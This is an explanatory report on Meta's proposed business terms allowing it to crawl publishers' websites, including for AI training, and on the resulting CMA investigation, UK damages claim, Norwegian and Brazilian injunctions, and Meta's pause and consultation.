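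But the EU court applied a rule that people must freely consent to the use of their personal data, and no such rule protects a newspaper's articles. Copyright law allows a business to license its work in a standard contract, even on poor terms. The 2023 ruling also came after Brexit, so UK courts can consider it but don't have to follow it. If they did follow it, Meta might offer a paid Page without the crawling clause. The CMA could still object if the fee was so high that nearly all publishers accepted crawling to avoid it.

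The UK case covers much of the same conduct. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition law academic, is claiming damages for more than 46 million people who used Facebook in the UK between February 2016 and October 2023. Gormsen alleges that Facebook made them hand over data about their activity on other websites and apps without paying for it. Fountain Court's *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy* (2026) puts the claim at about £3 billion. Tobin's *Facebook Faces $3.7B UK Mass Action Over Market Dominance* (2024) reports that Meta has called it "entirely without merit". The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order (Directions)* (2026) sets a ten-week trial starting on 2 October 2028, so the allegations are still unproven.

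Meta's main argument in 2024 was that a court must weigh everything users gave against everything they received. Facebook was free and popular, so users might have had a fair bargain even after handing over more data. Gormsen compared the bargain before and after 2014, when Facebook allegedly began collecting the extra data. If the exchange was fair before then, and Facebook later took more without offering much more in return, the new exchange might be unfair. The Court of Appeal thought Gormsen's argument had "a surface logic" and refused Meta permission to appeal.

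Publishers could make the same comparison between the 2024 terms and the revised ones. Meta would reply that the revised terms only described what its crawlers already did, so it was not asking for more. The CMA can test that claim against Meta's crawling records.

Gormsen's economist also proposes using a standard bargaining model to work out what a fair exchange would have been. The model calculates how much better off the two sides would be in total with a deal than without one, and divides that gain between them. Suppose the Marlsea Courier's archive is worth £5,000 a year to Meta, and licensing it would cost the Courier £1,000 in other income. The deal creates £4,000 of value. If they split that equally, Meta pays £3,000, which leaves each side £2,000 better off.

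Now suppose that the Courier's Facebook Page is worth £20,000 a year, and that Meta will close the Page unless the Courier licenses its archive for free. The Courier would agree, because losing £1,000 is better than losing £20,000. Its agreement would be weak evidence that the price was fair. Meta could object that the Page is valuable and free, and that the Courier is still £19,000 better off than it would be without Facebook. The choice between these two views of the bargain is likely to matter in both cases.

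In July 2026 Gormsen won a further ruling that could help publishers. In *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen* (2026), the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to exclude "user damages" from competition claims. User damages are a reasonable fee that a court can award for the unauthorised use of someone's property, even if the owner lost no money. The judgment quotes a 1914 example in which a man who takes another's horse from its stable and returns it unharmed can't avoid paying by saying that the horse benefited from the exercise. Macfarlanes' *You can’t take something for nothing* notes that whether to award user damages is a question for the trial.

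A small newspaper often can't identify any licensing income it has lost, so a claim for a reasonable fee would suit it well. Publishers would also find it easier than Facebook users to prove the size of the fee. According to Fountain Court, one of Meta's defences is that it would never have paid users for their data. Meta would find it difficult to say the same to publishers, because it already pays News Corp and others for their journalism.

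In other respects publishers are worse placed than Gormsen's claimants. They are businesses with trade bodies and lawyers, and they can block a crawler on their own servers, while most Facebook users had no practical way to stop the tracking. Some of the data in Gormsen's claim was very sensitive, including searches about HIV medication. A court might have less sympathy for a company whose published articles Meta had scraped.

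### How the case could end

The CMA could close the case without a decision, either because the evidence is weak or because it has better uses for its staff. It closed its investigation into Apple's App Store this way in August 2024, saying that the new digital markets regime might be a better way to address its concerns. It could do the same here if its board chose Meta as its next candidate for strategic market status. Publishers would then have to wait for a conduct rule.

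Meta could also offer commitments, which are promises that become legally binding once the CMA accepts them. The CMA can't require a company to offer any, and has to consult those affected before accepting them. If Meta broke them, the CMA could reopen the case or ask a court to enforce them. Meta's public promise to consult publishers isn't legally binding.

The 2023 commitments are a useful guide to what Meta might offer. Meta agreed to use "all reasonable endeavours" to stop staff using data that identified an advertiser to develop products that competed with that advertiser. It also agreed to train employees every year and pay for an independent trustee to monitor compliance. The promise about product development should last until about May 2029, but it probably doesn't protect publishers from crawling. Meta's staff rule implementing this promise covers non-public information from advertisers'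 use of its advertising services. Freely available articles are public, and Meta would get paywalled ones by crawling publishers' websites, not from their advertising.

A commitment to let businesses refuse crawling and keep their accounts would be easier to monitor, because anyone could read the contract. The CMA would still need to check what the crawlers did and decide whether publishers should have to opt out or Meta should leave their content alone unless they opt in. The CMA's *Investigation into Meta's (formerly Facebook) use of data* records a precedent for protecting everyone by default. In August 2024, the CMA accepted a change that let Meta exclude certain advertising data from Facebook Marketplace for all advertisers, so they did not have to opt out individually.

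If Meta does not settle, the CMA can send it a statement of objections, which sets out the provisional case and the evidence. Meta can respond before the CMA reaches a final decision. If the CMA finds an infringement, it can order Meta to change its terms and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion, the maximum fine would be around $16 billion.

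Any real fine would almost certainly be far lower. The CMA starts with a percentage of the company's UK sales in the affected market and adjusts it for how long the infringement lasted. The crawling clause has not yet applied to anyone, so a large fine would probably have to be based on the existing terms. Publishers might care more about the finding of abuse, because they could rely on it in a damages claim without proving the abuse again. After a settlement, they would have to prove it themselves.

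The Act sets no deadline for an investigation, and previous ones have varied widely in length. The table shows how long this one would take at the pace of five earlier cases.

| CMA case | Opened | Ended | Result | Meta's terms at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's plan to remove cookies from Chrome | January 2021 | February 2022 | Commitments | November 2027 |
| Amazon's use of sellers' data | July 2022 | November 2023 | Commitments | February 2028 |
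| Meta's use of advertisers' data | June 2021 | November 2023 | Commitments | March 2029 |
| Apple's App Store terms | March 2021 | August 2024 | Closed without a decision | March 2030 |
| Pfizer and Flynn's epilepsy drug prices | May 2013 | December 2016 | Infringement | May 2030 |

The CMA probably hopes to be quicker. It has planned three months of initial information gathering, compared with 13 months in the earlier Meta case, and Cardell said it would work towards a "swift and satisfactory resolution". A swift resolution is easier to achieve through commitments than through an infringement decision, which Meta could appeal. In 2018, Pfizer and Flynn persuaded the tribunal to overturn the finding of abuse against them, and the CMA did not issue a new decision until July 2022.

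## Meta's delay, pause and consultation

Meta abandoned its timetable within two weeks, while the CMA's investigation could take years. Meta delayed the start date once, then promised to consult publishers, then took the draft down without setting a new date. The wording of the crawling clause did not change throughout. An older contract, which Meta never suspended, still lets it crawl the websites of businesses that advertise with it.

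### From 30 October to no date

Meta announced the first delay in an email to Reuters on Friday 23 October. The terms would start on 20 November, giving Meta time to explain "what's changing and what's not". Rijo pointed out that Meta had offered to explain the text but had not said it would amend it. The delay also covered the Self-Serve Ad Terms, the contract for businesses that place ads through Ads Manager or Meta's similar tools.

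On 28 October Meta's Andy Stone posted on X that the company did "not plan to make policy changes without a full consultation" with industry groups. Stone expected the consultation might run past 20 November, "in which case we'd delay implementation".

Reporters disagreed about what this conditional promise meant. Bell (2026), in *Meta weighs delaying 'alarming' new business terms as backlash grows*, treated a further delay as a possibility. Two days later Katz (2026), in *Meta Faces UK Antitrust Investigation Over Plans to Use Publishers’ Content*, wrote that Meta had agreed to pause the changes. The CMA also said in a press release that day that Meta had "since put on hold" the revision, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026). By 2 November, Hutchinson's (2026) headline was *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*, but on 4 November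 Press Gazette still gave the deadline as 20 November.

Press Gazette was formally right, because Meta had not yet withdrawn the date, but the CMA was right in practice. Meta had said it did not plan to change the terms without a full consultation, and it could hardly have completed one with the world's publishers in 23 days. Still, a publisher deciding whether to delete its accounts had good reason to keep 20 November in mind, since a company can abandon a spokesman's post more easily than a notice to its customers.

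Meta gave that notice on Thursday 5 November. According to Tameez, the company took down the preview of the new terms and announced in its Business Help Center that the updates "are now paused and will not take effect on November 20, 2026". The notice covered four contracts: the Commercial Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms, and Meta's terms for product catalogues and for generative AI in advertisements.

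A few reports give other dates. In *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, Cole (2026) wrote on 5 November that Meta had announced the pause "earlier this week", and credited a Los Angeles Times story of 3 November. That story was probably about Stone's promise, which the Associated Press had covered the day before. The Express Tribune's *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place* (2026), a republished Reuters story, says Meta unveiled the terms on 19 October and planned to start them on 20 October. Both dates must be wrong, because Nieman Lab had reported the terms and their 30 October start date on 15 October.

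### The three-stage consultation

Meta published its plan for the consultation on 18 November. The fullest account is in a Japanese news site's report, 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026).

Meta is first collecting objections. It has met publishers from various countries and international trade bodies, and expects these talks to continue for several months. It will then review the original wording in light of them. In early 2027, before any new terms take effect, it plans to discuss a redraft with publishers, other interested groups and regulators, and to write a guide explaining the terms.

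This offer is better than the one Meta made on 23 October because Meta now says it will revise the text, though it has not said which clauses it will change. Meta also decides whom to consult and which objections to accept, whereas the CMA had a legal duty to consult on its rules for Google. UK publishers have no comparable leverage over Meta's process, except that the CMA can keep its case open while Meta redrafts.

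In the November meetings, Meta described products that it hopes future changes to the terms will make possible. This does not fit easily with its statement in October that the update did not change how it used crawlers. The products may have nothing to do with news, but publishers could reasonably ask which of them need content from other companies' websites.

Meta has promised its usual notice before new terms start, but appears to have set no date by early December. It previously gave businesses four weeks' notice, from 2 to 30 October. If it produced a redraft in mid-January, discussed it for a month and gave the same notice, the terms would start in mid-March 2027. The CMA's initial information gathering also runs until January, so it may have a new draft to consider when it chooses its next step.

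### What the pause left in force

Until then, the March 2024 Commercial Terms still apply. They contain no crawling clause, so a newspaper that runs a Facebook Page but has never advertised on Meta's platforms has not licensed its website under them.

A newspaper that advertises with Meta is in a different position. Kubicki reports that the Self-Serve Ad Terms dated 22 August 2025 let Meta crawl advertisers' domains and URLs, and Southern adds that this includes crawling for training. Rijo's description of the proposed clause as adding AI training rights can still be right, because the training permission would have been new to the Commercial Terms, which are a separate contract. *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (Southern, 2026) described the October proposal as widening rights that ad buyers had already granted.

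| UK publisher | Crawling permission during the pause | Permission under the proposed clause |
|---|---|---|
| Has a Page but has never advertised | None in the Commercial Terms | Sites "associated with" its products, and pages made available through its own or users' use of Meta |
| Advertises through Ads Manager | Its own domains and URLs | The same wider permission |
| Makes no business use of Meta | None | None |

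The existing permission therefore binds fewer publishers and covers fewer websites than the proposed one, but it may be broader on training. Meta removed the word "train" from the draft Commercial Terms on 16 October, but that edit has never taken effect, and the advertising terms from 2025 still allow training. How much this matters depends on what Meta trains, because an advertising tool is less of a threat to a newspaper than a news chatbot is.

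Many small publishers are probably bound without realising it. According to Rijo, the advertising terms apply whenever an advertiser uses Ads Manager or another self-serve tool to create, submit or deliver an advertisement. That seems to include "boosting" a post on a Page, so a weekly newspaper that once paid £20 to promote a story may have accepted them. If a newspaper group owns forty local titles and advertises only one, it is unclear whether the permission covers that title's website or all forty.

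The Marlsea Courier, the invented weekly that advertises its subscriptions on Facebook, would be among the publishers bound. MOW advised publishers to delete both their Pages and their advertising accounts. During the pause, deleting the advertising account matters more, because the Page does not give Meta permission to crawl. The Courier could stop advertising and keep its followers, but it could not take back anything Meta had already copied.

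The Courier could also keep advertising and block Meta's crawlers in robots.txt. Meta repeated in November that it follows the file. 日本時事新聞 notes that a change can take up to 24 hours to work because the crawlers store a copy of the old instructions. If the Courier's contract permits the crawling, the Courier would be relying on Meta's stated practice, as with the proposed clause.

### The injunctions in Norway and Brazil

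The Norwegian publishers' trade body, Mediebedriftenes Landsforening (MBL), went to court without waiting for a regulator. It asked the Oslo District Court for a temporary injunction to stop the terms taking effect until the court could decide whether they were legal. Tobitt (2026) reported the application on 27 October in *Norwegian media companies take Meta to court over AI scraping terms*. MBL represents the newspaper groups Schibsted, Amedia, Polaris and Mentor Media, as well as the broadcasters NRK and TV2.

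MBL argued that publishers could refuse the terms only by deleting their accounts and losing touch with Norwegian Facebook and Instagram users. NRK's legal director, Olav Nyhus, said the public broadcaster could not do that because it has a duty to reach people and relies heavily on these platforms for distribution. This is evidence of dependence on Meta, and the BBC could make much the same argument in Britain. Fjell-Ljom, the local newspaper in Røros, has decided to leave and set 1 January as the date, so it still has time to reconsider.

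The court granted the injunction on 28 October at the request of 180 media companies, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. MBL's chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, said the court had agreed that Meta was dominant in the relevant market and that the terms were unreasonable. That suggests the case rested on competition law. Norway's ban on abuse of dominance closely resembles the UK's. But Vindfeld's account is the winning side's summary of a provisional ruling. A Norwegian court normally grants such an order if the applicant shows that its claim is probably valid and it needs protection before trial. The court can require less if delay would be dangerous.

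The Norwegian publishers obtained their injunction two days before the CMA opened its case and more than three weeks before the terms were due to start. The injunction was also binding, whereas Meta could have withdrawn Stone's promise. MBL called Meta's assurances insufficient, apparently for this reason.

The CMA's procedure has other advantages. The CMA can compel Meta to produce documents, while a court deciding in a few days has to rely largely on what the parties give it. An interim direction from the CMA could also protect every UK business that uses Meta, including those that cannot afford a lawyer. The Norwegian order covered only the companies that applied. MBL's members account for about 97% of Norway's newspaper circulation, so few newspapers were left out, but a café or a shop would have had no protection.

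UK publishers could have tried something similar. A single newspaper might balk at promising to compensate Meta if the claim failed at trial, but a group of NMA members could have shared that risk. The Competition Appeal Tribunal also has a fast-track procedure, intended mainly for smaller businesses, in which it can cap or waive that promise. The harder problem would have been the English test for an injunction, under which the court considers whether damages would be an adequate remedy. Publishers' own demands for payment suggest that damages would be adequate. After 23 October, publishers would also have had to explain why the matter was urgent, although the Oslo court granted its order despite the delay.

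Less is known about Brazil. Tameez reports that a court there issued a preliminary injunction some time between Stone's post on 28 October and 5 November, in a case brought by media organisations. Nieman Lab's headline on the ruling described a ban on using journalistic content without authorisation, which sounds broader than suspending a contract.

MBL also made three demands, which UK publishers could use to judge Meta's redraft. It wants Meta to commit in its terms to respecting publishers' objections to scraping, to use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement, and not to make publishers less visible on its platforms for refusing to sign. Meta should find the commitment on scraping easiest to accept, because it says it already obeys robots.txt. Payment would be much harder, because it would turn a clause about access into a licensing negotiation with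 every publisher.

### Why Meta retreated

The CMA said the first delay followed its "active engagement" with Meta. The dates are consistent with that, but others were also pressuring the company.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure on Meta | Meta's step |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 October | Nieman Lab reports the clause | Deletes "train" from the draft |
| 19–21 October | CMA writes to Meta and arranges a meeting | |
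| 22 October | Trade bodies send letters; Reuters reports MOW's complaints | |
| 23 October | | Moves the start to 20 November |
| 27 October | Press reports the Norwegian application and a US senator's letter | |
| 28 October | Norwegian court grants an injunction | Promises consultation |
| 30 October | CMA opens its investigation | |
| By 5 November | Brazilian court grants an injunction | Pauses the updates |
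| 18 November | | Publishes its consultation plan |

Neither court action nor the letters from the US senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, can explain the first delay, because the courts had not acted by 23 October and the senators' letters date from the end of the month, according to Tameez. The dates cannot separate the CMA's influence from that of the publishers, whose trade bodies around the world sent their letters on 22 October, as Guaglione reports. The News/Media Alliance alone wrote on behalf of more than 2,000 publishers.

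The CMA may not deserve all the credit. Meta delayed the terms everywhere, although it publishes a separate UK English version and could perhaps have delayed only that one. It had also reworded the clause on 16 October, three days before the CMA wrote to it, so bad publicity alone had already led to one change.

On the other hand, the News/Media Alliance had asked Meta to withdraw the terms, and Meta only delayed them by three weeks without changing the wording. The delay seems more like an attempt to gain time with regulators, who were asking questions days before the deadline. Reuters thought it "could stave off potential regulatory action", Rijo reports, and the European Commission welcomed it. Regulators in London and Brussels probably strongly influenced the first delay, but publishers' complaints had helped draw them in.

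The promise of 28 October is harder to explain, because the Norwegian ruling came on the same day. Tameez places the ruling after Stone's post, but the post's identification number on X, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to about 4.50pm in Oslo. If the court ruled during office hours, it ruled first. Even so, Meta would have needed time to agree on a promise to publishers worldwide, so it was probably already preparing one, perhaps with the Norwegian application in mind. Schiff's letter was also public by then. Objections from both parties in Washington made it harder for Meta to present the dispute as foreign regulators attacking an American company.

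The CMA opened its investigation two days after Stone's promise, so the investigation could have influenced the promise only if Meta expected it, which is plausible after more than a week of talks. The investigation better explains the formal pause on 5 November. If Meta had introduced the terms on 20 November as planned, it would have done so during an open case and risked the CMA imposing interim measures. In Norway, it would also have defied a court.

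Meta attributed the pause to concerns it had heard from publishers and others. Meta wants newspapers to keep advertising, so it has a reason to say that it listened to them. The CMA is under pressure to show results, which gives it a reason to mention its own engagement. Meta's internal messages from late October would be better evidence than either statement. The CMA can require Meta to hand them over if they are relevant to its case, but it might never publish them.
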